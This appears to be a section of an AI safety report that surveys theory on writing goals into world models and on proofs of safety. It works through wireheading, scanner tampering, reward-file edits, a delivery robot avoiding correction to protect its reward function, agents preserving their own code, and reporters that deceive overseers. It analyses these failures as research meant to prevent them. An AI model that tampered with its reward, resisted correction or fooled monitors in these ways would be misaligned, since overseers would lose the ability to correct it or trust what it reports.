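Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that an explicit model would be at least slightly easier to read than a neural network of the same ability. They disagree about how much easier, and their figures are guesses. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a gap of 1,000 units between present understanding and the level needed to safely trust a very large model with critical decisions. The commenter guessed that turning the network into a fully labelled causal network, somewhat smaller and with every node correctly tied to the world, would close the gap by perhaps 1 to 5 units.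 Someone impressed by the Unity engine would presumably give a much higher estimate.

The theorems don't settle whether people could read a learned world model. Legg's result gives a minimum length for predictors that must cope with everything. The result of Richens and colleagues guarantees that a model can be extracted, but not that it will be short or have named variables. Existing explicit models are still too small to settle the question. Tests with human inspectors can measure the difference on small systems, and comparisons of capability can show how much capability is lost by making a model readable. Neither method yet gives a value of M for a model that could run a hospital or a power grid, or the share of its variable names that would be right.

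## Theory on writing a goal into a world model

If people can read even part of an AI's world model, designers can define the goal in the model's terms. They can reward the AI for an outcome inferred from the model, such as a parcel being in the customer's hallway, rather than for a signal that usually accompanies that outcome. This is the strongest argument that explicit models make goals easier to specify. It grew out of work on a hypothetical agent that understands its world as well as any agent could and still does the wrong thing.

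### AIXI and the delusion box

Marcus Hutter defined that agent, AIXI, as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so a program ten bits shorter starts with 1,024 times the weight. AIXI discards any program that contradicts what it has seen. It then looks ahead through every sequence of actions and observations and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal and that no computer can run it. AIXI is useful as the limiting case of a structured agent, because its faults cannot be due to poor modelling or poor planning.

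Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give the value of a history h of actions and observations as

v(h) = w × u(h) + maxₐ Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) v(h, a, o)

Here u scores the history, w sets how much the present moment counts, and ρ is the predicted probability of observation o after action a. For AIXI, u is the latest reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation.

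Ring and Orseau then gave agents of this type a delusion box, a device that can rewrite observations before the agent receives them. Each action now consists of an ordinary action in the world and a small program for the box to run. At first the box passes observations through unchanged.

A reward maximiser will program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the box existing and expects an average reward of r if it never uses one. Using the box gives an expected reward above p. Leaving it alone gives less than pr + (1 − p), even if honest work would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore switches to the box by the time p passes 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, that threshold is about 71%, and the agent can become that confident by exploring.

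Two other designs fail similarly. An agent whose goal refers only to its observations feeds itself those that count as success, and an agent that scores points for correct predictions feeds itself something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, since it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can overwrite the agent's program. Under fairly simple conditions, the reward maximiser then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact, because only losing that code could still lower its reward. They argue for most of these results without fully proving them. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

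The reward maximiser can set its own reward while leaving the rest of its observations untouched and modelling the world perfectly. The fault is entirely in u, which refers to a number on the input channel.

### Points for the reading or for the delivery

The delivery robot can face the same choice. It loses 3 points for the time and battery it uses trying to deliver a parcel. The delivery succeeds with probability 0.9, and a successful delivery makes a scanner read "delivered". The robot could instead tamper with the scanner, which loses it 1 point and always produces that reading.

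| Plan | 10 points per "delivered" reading | 10 points per actual delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 |
| Tamper with the scanner | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

Raising the reward per reading doesn't help. At R points per reading, tampering scores R − 1 and delivery scores 0.9R − 3, so tampering scores higher for every positive R. A better lock on the scanner would help if it made the robot lose more than 4 points by tampering, but only until the robot found an easier way in. Rewarding actual deliveries makes tampering worse than doing nothing.

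But the robot can't observe deliveries directly, so it has to use its world model to infer whether one happened. The model predicts that a tampered scanner will read "delivered" wherever the parcel is, so the reading is not evidence of a delivery, and the parcel is still in the hold.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned this into a general recipe. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the internal states of that model:

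u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here q is the most probable model given the history h, and z is a possible history of the model's hidden states. For the robot, the sum is 10 times the probability of delivery, minus costs. The history h must include the agent's actions, because otherwise the agent couldn't account for having blinded itself.

Hibbard illustrated the recipe with a world of three bits that step through a repeating pattern, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them flips. The agent sees two of the bits and scores a point whenever it correctly names the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, as in a simple delusion box. Hibbard proved that it won't, because its points depend on the real hidden bit and overwriting its observations would make its answers less accurate. The hidden bit always equals one of the visible bits a step earlier, so an agent that keeps observing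 them is always right. If it overwrites what it sees, his equations imply that its accuracy falls to 99% two steps after its last real observation, 98% after four, and eventually 50%.

That reason disappears in a fully predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model has nothing to learn by looking. Hibbard also worked from examples and didn't prove the result for a broad class of agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states a more general version, in which any agent whose utility depends only on the real state of the world, and not on its delusions, has no incentive to delude itself. Hibbard objected that his functions were different in spirit. The 2016 paper also distinguishes self-delusion from another kind of cheating, in which an agent that is still learning its utility function distorts the evidence in favour of a function that is easier to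 satisfy.

All of this assumes that the model is right about tampering. Suppose that in all the robot's training data the scanner read "delivered" exactly when a parcel had arrived, and the robot then discovers a test button that produces the same reading. If its model gives probability x that pressing the button delivers the parcel, pressing it scores 10x − 1, and the robot prefers the button once x passes 0.7. The utility function still refers to actual deliveries, but the robot presses the button because its model predicts that this will probably deliver the parcel. In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, but points out that inaccurate ones cause simpler disasters anyway. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to use it.

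### Judging plans by the current reward function

Instead of tampering with the scanner, the robot could edit the file that holds its reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a separate problem from tampering with the reward function's inputs. Suppose that for 1 point of effort the robot can change the file so that standing still earns 1,000 points. If it plans for whatever reward it will receive, the edit is worth a net 999 points.

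Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 remedy is to score predicted futures with the agent's current reward function. Standing still is worth nothing under today's payoff file, so the edit scores −1. The agent switches from maximising Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to maximising Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where Θₖ is the reward function installed at the current time k. Everitt and colleagues explain the effect with causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from the agent's action to its score. The future payoff file lies on such a path under the first formula. The second formula uses today's file, which is not on such a path because its contents were set before the action.

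A harder choice remains, since people may need to change the file themselves. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but at first the reward function rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also switch the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles.

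| How the agent scores a plan | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| By the reward function in force at each future step | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| By today's function, allowing for how a change would alter its own later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By today's function, as if it would control all its later actions | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

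The second agent is the worrying one because its reward function is protected from correction as well as tampering. Suppose the depot plans to have the delivery robot leave parcels in lobby lockers from tomorrow, when it has 20 parcels to deliver. Under today's reward function, each delivery to a flat has an expected score of 6 and a locker drop scores 0, so the robot would lose at least 120 points by accepting the update. A robot that takes this loss into account would give up as many as 120 points to stay out of wireless range. A robot that plans as if nothing will change has no reason to hide, and starts using the lockers when the update arrives. But it also has no reason to protect the file from accidents.

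These results depend on certain assumptions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the depot's other robots could read a robot's file, that robot might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also analyse agents that treat the intended reward function as unknown and learn it from people. Such agents have no reason to corrupt the learning process, but they may want more information than people would like to give, and in extreme cases might interrogate someone to get it.

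To address tampering with inputs, Everitt and colleagues used Hibbard's idea of a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input. Under similar assumptions, an agent that plans as if its model won't change has no reason to corrupt that model. This result depends on the reward function correctly interpreting the agent's beliefs. Otherwise, the agent can score well by forming beliefs that the reward function misinterprets. Their analysis also leaves open how to specify a good reward function.

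The incentive argument requires an agent with separate beliefs, planner and reward function, but it does not require an explicit model. Everitt and colleagues allow the beliefs to be the internal state of a recurrent neural network. A neural world model with a planner has the required separation, unlike an end-to-end network. An explicit model has an extra advantage at the next step, when somebody has to specify which part of the beliefs the reward function should read.

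### Finding the variable that means "delivered"

Writing a goal into a hand-built model is easy, because the designers created the variable called "delivered" and can attach 10 points to it. A learned model doesn't exist yet when they write the utility function, so Hibbard proposed writing the function as a specification, such as a name, a description or a set of pictures, and having the agent search its learned model for a match. In his three-bit example, the specification is "the variable you can't see", and exactly one variable fits. He acknowledged that in other cases nothing might match, or several things might.

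Several matches are the more dangerous outcome for the robot. Suppose the specification is a thousand photographs of completed deliveries. The robot's learned model may contain one variable for a parcel having reached the customer and another for a "delivered" reading on the scanner, and both were true in all thousand cases. If the search attaches the 10 points to the second variable, tampering is worth 9 again, and the work on incentives has achieved nothing. This is the naming problem from the argument over readability, except that a planner is now optimizing for the wrong variable.

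Someone who can find both variables can inspect cases where the scanner broke and see which variable stayed true. They need examples in which the two variables differ, but they don't need to understand the rest of the model. So a goal about one concrete event requires a few variables that people have checked thoroughly and a guarantee that those variables will keep the same meaning, but not a fully readable world model.

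### When the model revises its ontology

That guarantee is hard to give for an agent that keeps learning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear in the model at all. Its predictions improve, but its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model. AIXI never has this problem, because the format of its observations and rewards stays the same whatever it learns. De Blanc considered this a poor solution, since people care about the world and a reward is only a proxy for it.

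He proposes translating the goal. If U scores the states of the old model, and a function φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states, then applying φ followed by U scores the new states. He chose φ, along with a second function going the other way, so that each model could simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating into the other model, predicting there, and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly.

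De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five positions. A simple search, started from random values ten times, found a good translation. The ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle position was split about evenly between the two old middle positions. All the utility therefore stayed at the right-hand end, as most people would want. He called the method ad hoc and said it would be too slow for large models.

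The corridor is an easy case because the new model adds a position but leaves the meaning of "the right-hand end" clear. The delivery robot can face a harder one. Its first model has two states for a parcel, in the hold and delivered. After a few months it learns a better model with three states: in the hold, with a neighbour, and with the customer. The scanner gives the same reading for the last two, and the hold is empty in both, so a translation based on matching predictions would map both to the old "delivered" and give each 10 points.

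Handing the parcel to the customer still scores 6. Giving it to the first neighbour who opens a door always works and loses 1 point, so it scores 9. The robot now does its job worse, even though its model of the building has improved and nobody has tampered with anything. De Blanc required a translation between the two models to depend only on their structure, not their labels, and that structure never included what the designers meant by "delivered".

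An explicit model would at least make the problem visible. A supervisor who saw one state split into two could give the neighbour 2 points, and leaving parcels there would then score 1. The robot could also stop and ask whenever a variable in its utility function changed. With a neural state, the same revision might appear as a slight shift in several hundred numbers. This advantage of explicit models shrinks if the agent revises thousands of variables a day and people have to rule on each one.

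### Values that refer to things the model lacks

Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values also refer to variables in a model, their own, so there is a problem even if the AI never changes its mind. A customer who sends her grandmother a birthday present wants her grandmother to be happy. She doesn't see that happiness directly, but merely believing in it wouldn't satisfy her. The robot's model has variables for parcels, doors and routes, but none for the grandmother's happiness.

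Adding a variable sometimes solves the problem, but people can also care about things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts and wants the ghosts to actually be happy. An AI that adopts this person's model of the world will make bad predictions. A better model contains no ghosts, so the goal has no meaning in it. The general difficulty, which Wentworth calls the pointers problem, is to determine which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables that a person's values are about, and what it would mean for them to correspond.

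Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't solve the problem of writing a goal into a world model. An AI might show someone pictures from many possible futures and ask for a ranking. The person ranks a future lower if a mass grave appears in the news, but doesn't notice when a killing went unreported. The AI may conclude that people prefer atrocities to go unreported. Observing people's behaviour isn't enough to learn what they value either, because they care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

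Wentworth saw some hope of solving the problem. Trees recur all over the Earth, and looking at one helps in predicting the next, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern. The same is probably true of a parcel in a hallway, so the robot's designers can make good progress on goals about parcels. Goals about welfare, consent or manipulation are harder, and they matter most for a powerful system.

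### A reporter that answers as a person would

If nobody can find the right variable by hand, designers could train a second system to answer questions about the first one's beliefs, and write the goal in terms of its answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analysed this plan using the example of an AI that operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. The AI has a learned predictor that forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search procedure that looks for sequences whose forecast footage looks good. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. If the predictor can forecast what a tampered camera will show, it must in some sense contain the information that someone tampered with the camera.

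The aim is to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers for simple cases. Christiano and colleagues' main test case assumes that the predictor does inference on a Bayes net, like Wentworth's sprinkler diagram, and that people think with a different Bayes net. In this report's terms, that predictor is an explicit probabilistic model with no labels.

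Two reporters would do equally well in training. One is a direct translator. If the predictor has a node for what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond among those nodes and outputs its location. The other is a simulator, which outputs what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, which covers every example with a reliable label. They give different answers when the AI finds a plan that would fool a person, and then only the direct translator reveals the deception. If the people who label the data ever make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them.

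In the delivery robot example, the labellers would watch a hallway camera. If training produces the simulator, it outputs "yes" when the robot tapes a photograph of a parcel over the lens, and the robot again scores 9 for tampering.

Christiano and colleagues went through a series of remedies and looked for a case that would defeat each one.

- **Better labels.** Someone who plans a trick can label the result correctly when observers can't. But a reporter could simulate a very careful person who checks for every trick that people know, and it would still miss tricks that depend on physics nobody understands.
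- **Teaching people what the AI knows.** AI assistants could speed up science until people understood the new tricks as well. But acquiring knowledge in a form people understand might take far more computation than training the predictor did.
- **Preferring simple reporters.** The simulator has to contain a whole human model, so a penalty on complexity should count against it. But the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays the same size.
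- **Preferring fast reporters.** The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found this more hopeful, but only if the training questions are hard enough to make simulating a person expensive.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* include a proposal that uses pairs of worlds with identical video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A simulator has to answer the same way in both, so the designers could reward reporters whose answers differ. The weakness seems to be that a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some irrelevant difference between the worlds.

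This analysis counts against the hope that a probabilistic format is enough, because the full difficulty arises even with a predictor that does textbook inference. It counts for much less against explicit models in general. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could conceive of any way it might fail, however unlikely. They also assumed that training had found the predictor's variables without regard to human concepts. In a model that engineers wrote, or one that a learner assembled from parts with known meanings, much of the translation between the model's variables and human concepts is already done. Even for the unlabelled net, they thought that people who could watch it run might eventually recognise which nodes matched their own concepts, perhaps after a few years of work, but they knew of no way to be sure of this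 for every net.

### LeCun's built-in objectives

In a 2022 position paper, deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun proposed an agent that uses part of the structured approach. It has a learned world model, a planner, and a separate module called the intrinsic cost, which scores the states that the world model predicts. The planner searches for actions that keep the cost low, and a trainable critic estimates costs further in the future. Designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost so that neither learning nor outsiders can change it, which LeCun expects to make the agent controllable. Although the intrinsic cost gives designers an explicit place to write the goal, they have no readable vocabulary to write it in, because the world model represents each state as a vector of learned numbers.

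The paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company and in the joy of people nearby. Steven Byrnes replied that this leaves the central problem unsolved. Several of the drives would make an AI harder to control. For example, a robot that minimises hunger, meaning low battery, has a reason to make sure that nobody can refuse to recharge it. The paper also describes the friendly drives in a few phrases, without code to produce them.

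Byrnes tried to fill the gap, though he allowed that LeCun might have meant something else. People could rate thousands of video frames for whether someone nearby is happy or in pain, and designers could train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it as part of the cost. The agent would then search for plans that this network rates highly, including plans unlike anything the raters saw. Suppose the network badly overrates one plan in 100,000. A planner that compares a million plans will find about ten of those and probably rank them at the top. Byrnes imagined an agent that keeps people on a morphine drip while they thank it. The critic adds a second source of such errors, because it has to estimate the cost of situations the agent has never been in.

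Readers of his reply pointed out that the cost module takes its input from the world model's state, not from raw video. That could help, because the state might represent a happy person differently from a film of one. It also brings back the earlier difficulties. People would have to label vectors they can't read, and the vectors' meanings change as the world model learns, while the cost module has to stay fixed. Everitt and colleagues had already described this failure with a two-number example. One model may represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor may represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the world had changed.

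One reader suggested slowing the world model's learning so that people and the cost module could keep up, and training separate networks to put the states into words, which raises the problem of the reporter. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the design in answer to Byrnes. Byrnes thinks a solution exists. He guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would fit in hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but says nobody knows what those lines are. He also sees some value in LeCun's separation of parts, because engineers who know what each part is for can intervene in more ways, even if they can't read it.

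LeCun has since built a company around the design. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that he left Meta in late 2025, after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, and that his new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in backing. It also describes May 2026 preprints from his circle, which found that current models of this kind are still brittle. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, covers a July talk in which LeCun, now AMI's executive chairman, called large language models a dead end. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that in September AMI's vice-president for world models described the company as in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products. The company had explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

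LeCun doesn't share Byrnes's worry about where such systems could lead. Forlini (2026) reported his view in October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. No AMI product is in use, so outsiders can't yet check whether a hard-wired cost steers a learned planner as he expects.

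## Proofs of safety that rest on a world model

An explicit world model can be useful even if the agent is a neural network that nobody understands. Suppose the network proposes the delivery robot's routes. A separate program could use an explicit model of the building to predict what would happen on each route, and block any route that is too risky. People would have to trust the model and the checking program, but they wouldn't have to understand the network.

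In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues developed this idea into a general framework. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They cite civil engineering as an example of a better approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers had a better theory of bridges, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

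### A certificate for the delivery robot

The framework combines a world model and a safety specification with a verifier, which produces a certificate that others can check. The certificate proves that if the world behaves as the model describes, the system will meet the specification with at least a stated probability.

Suppose the robot's specification allows at most a 5% chance of running into any locked door over a shift of 20 deliveries. The robot takes two sensor readings at every door. Its certificate needs only five steps.

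| Step | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each door is locked with probability 0.2 | World model |
| 2 | At a locked door, each reading is wrongly "open" with probability 0.1, whatever the other reading was | World model |
| 3 | The robot tries a door only after two "open" readings | The robot's code |
| 4 | The chance of running into a locked door is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 per delivery | Arithmetic |
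| 5 | Over 20 deliveries the chance is at most 20 × 0.002 = 0.04 | Arithmetic |

The last step just adds up the chances, so it holds even if locked doors come in clusters.

The assumption at the end of step 2 is the one most likely to void the certificate. Suppose the sensor's mistakes come from glare that is still on the door a moment later, so the second reading always repeats the first. The chance of running into a locked door is then 0.02 per delivery, or about 33% over a shift if the doors are independent. The certificate's arithmetic is still correct, but the certificate no longer applies to this robot.

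Even a small departure from step 2 could break the 5% limit, which holds only if a wrong first reading is followed by a wrong second one at most 12.5% of the time. The model assumes 10%. If engineers measured a rate of 10%, they would need about 390 wrong first readings to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 12.5%. One trial in ten at a locked door produces a wrong first reading, so they would need nearly 4,000 trials. They would also have to repeat the trials whenever someone changed the sensor or the lighting.

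### Grades for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | Examples in between | Highest level | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, only assumptions implicit in the training data | 1: a black-box simulator. 3: probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | 3, after an audit |
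| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 2: natural language that a black-box AI interprets. 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context | 3 |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attempts to provoke failures. 8: a bound on how much remains unchecked after a finite time | A proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read | 10 |

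They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches level 8 or above. The robot's verifier gets the top grade, but step 2 could still be false. A system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own machinery and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

### Uncertainty without a single probability

The robot's model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a locked door, but a caretaker's habits may change in ways to which nobody can assign a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore let a world model return a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set. The verifier must check the specification against every distribution in the set. For human behaviour they suggest nondeterminism, in which the model lists the actions a person might take without assigning them probabilities, and the system has to be safe whichever one the person chooses.

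Suppose the probability that the caretaker locks any given door could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. In the worst case, the chance of running into a locked door is 20 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.06, so the verifier would not certify the robot. If the robot took three readings, the chance would fall to 0.006. It would be only 0.02 even if the caretaker locked every door, so the certificate would no longer need any assumption about the caretaker. But the robot would make more unnecessary detours, because it would get three "open" readings at only 73% of open doors, compared with 81% for two readings.

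The framework also allows for the chance that the whole model is wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, this lower bound is only 82% over 20 deliveries. The robot's certificate already accounts for four of the five percentage points of allowed risk, so ε would have to be below about one in 2,000. This correction is sensible, but it requires a value for ε, and it is hard to measure how often a model will fail in new conditions.

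### The difficulty moves to the model

Critics of the approach focus on this last problem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, argued that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing possible threats and asking directly whether each is a problem.

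He also argued that even a small language model, with a few billion numerical weights, is far too large for verification tools. That is a good objection to proofs about a network's weights, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't need such proofs, because their verifier can check each proposed action against the world model, however the network arrived at it.

Andrew Dickson made a similar case using examples from engineering. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that software bugs wouldn't make the lander fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal methods on the cars' onboard models, but no car comes with a proof that it won't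 crash.

Dickson thought the most serious threats would be even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, for example, a machine that makes DNA and provably keeps the risk of harmful uses below a set limit. Dickson argued that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect simulator, nobody could measure a particular body in enough detail to start the simulation.

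A reader objected that this argument addresses a much harder task than the one proposed, and the objection is partly right. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that can't make certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating bodies. But their broader example covers any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or poison, and Dickson's question about the model is fair for that example.

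He also asked how a buyer would know that a certificate describes the machine in front of them. The machine might have a faulty circuit or a secret back door, so the buyer would have to keep inspecting it. Dalrymple and colleagues want hardware that reveals tampering, and one of them has since suggested tying certificates to particular machines with cryptography. These measures could help the buyer identify the machine and detect tampering, but they wouldn't show that the robot's sensor errors were independent.

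### Cautious models and runtime monitors

The same co-author argued in a longer published reply to the critics that a safety model doesn't have to predict everything precisely, as long as it never rules out something that could happen. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. The three-reading certificate is a simple case, because it allows for anything the caretaker might do.

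Designers can therefore model only the variables that matter for safety. The reply's proposal for viruses is to check whether any protein in the virus could help it enter a human cell. This requires modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius, but it doesn't require simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. This project is much more plausible than the one Dickson described, but it covers only one route to harm, so DNA that codes for a poison, for instance, could pass.

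The reply's other main defence is runtime monitoring, which the original paper also recommended. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicted, and switches to a simple backup controller if the two diverge. For the delivery robot, the monitor could track how often the two readings disagree. If the errors are independent, the readings should disagree at 18% of doors, so there is only a 2% chance of a 20-door shift with no disagreements. If such a shift occurred, the monitor could put the robot on permanent detours before it had hit anything. But gathering this evidence would take most of a shift, and by then the robot would have run a substantial risk of hitting a door. Monitoring is therefore better suited to gradual or repeated errors than to a disaster that happens the first time the model is wrong.

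Designers can make the verifier's task easier by having it check only a short way ahead. In one arrangement, the verifier checks whether the backup controller could still recover if the main AI acted for two more steps. If not, the backup takes over immediately. This helps when a safe fallback exists, as it does for a robot that can stop in a corridor, but an aircraft or a power grid needs a much more capable backup.

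Hatfield-Dodds approved of runtime monitors but replied that they would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That seems too strong, since a monitor tests the condition on which the guarantee depends. His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that supporters use closed, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but dangerous general AI to argue that it is important. The co-author's reply accepts that the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots. Yet the reply also covers AI that can exploit human psychology, and another critic asked how anyone would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The co-author plans to contain such an AI and release only answers that a verifier can check, which would limit its uses.

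Another part of the reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least writes them down. That is an advantage, because an inspector can find step 2 in the robot's certificate and ask about glare, whereas nobody could find the corresponding assumption in an end-to-end network. The inspector could still miss the problem by not thinking of glare.

### Formal proof becomes cheaper

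In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues described formal verification as slow, specialised work and hoped that AI would take over much of it. AI was already improving quickly at writing proofs. Success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formally stated mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year, according to the co-author's reply.

But these are problems in pure mathematics, where nobody has to check that a definition matches the physical world. The robot's proof is only five lines long, so producing it faster would save little work, and the nearly 4,000 trials at locked doors would take as long as before. AI can draft world models and look for surprising consequences of a specification, as proposed in the reply to the critics, and this should reduce the work of modelling. But it can't determine how often glare causes a sensor error without data from the sensor.

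Easier proofs help most where the relevant part of the world is software. One of the paper's examples is translating a C program into Rust and proving that both versions do the same thing. The languages' rules define what each program does, so the model can be nearly exact, although it still needs assumptions about the hardware and possible attackers. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models and specifications, and the progress on miniF2F fits the part about proofs.

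### A bound on harm from many theories

The robot's certificate depends on one model of the sensor. An alternative is to keep many theories of the world, weigh them by the evidence, and act cautiously when a plausible one predicts harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out when this gives a guarantee. Suppose one of the theories is correct, but we don't know which. Following the majority could mean missing a danger that the correct theory predicts, but the highest probability of harm given by any of the theories can't be lower than the correct one.

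Suppose the robot has just had an "open" reading and is considering three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor works as designed | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The sensor always reads "open" | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Somebody locks doors as the robot approaches | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The posterior-weighted average risk is about 0.05. If the operators accept a risk of up to 0.1, the robot will try the door, although the real risk is 0.2 if the sensor is stuck.

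The cautious rule ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the worst forecast among the theories it keeps. With α at 0.05, the rule drops the third theory and puts the risk at 0.20. With α at 0.004, it keeps all three and puts the risk at 0.60. The robot takes the detour in both cases.

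Bengio and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every action:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept,

provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. The proof uses a fact about Bayesian updating. Unlucky data can lower the posterior of the true theory, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the true theory starts at 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.005. Any α below 0.005 will then keep it on the list.

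They also proved a simpler result for observations that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With enough such data, it suffices to check the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. In the table, that theory is the working sensor, which would put the risk at only 0.03. The theorem guarantees that such underestimates eventually stop, but it gives no general figure for how much data that takes. And a robot's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they aren't independent draws.

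Both results require the true theory to have a prior above zero, so neither holds if the model is misspecified. A very small prior is also a problem. If the shortest correct description of the robot's world takes 1,000 bits and each bit halves the prior, α has to be below 2^−1000. The rule then keeps every rival theory that the data haven't made extremely improbable, and one of them will probably predict disaster.

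An experiment showed how much reward this caution can sacrifice, even in a tiny world. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent considered at most 1,024 theories, always including the true one. Over 10,000 games, the cautious rule with a small α caused few explosions, but it blocked almost every action and earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the weighted average, a simpler rule with no such guarantee. The theorem holds, but the cautious rule didn't clearly beat the weighted average at any setting tested.

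The scanner problem from the theory of goals also arises here. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when somebody records harm. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails, after which the wrong one fits better. With a small enough α, the system probably keeps both theories until then. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can avoid the first case of tampering. This is better than relying on the data to find the right theory, but somebody must have included that theory with a reasonable prior.

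### Scientist AI

The oracle results don't show how to estimate these posteriors for anything as complicated as the real world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probability that statements are true and have no goals of its own. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, the nonprofit developing it.

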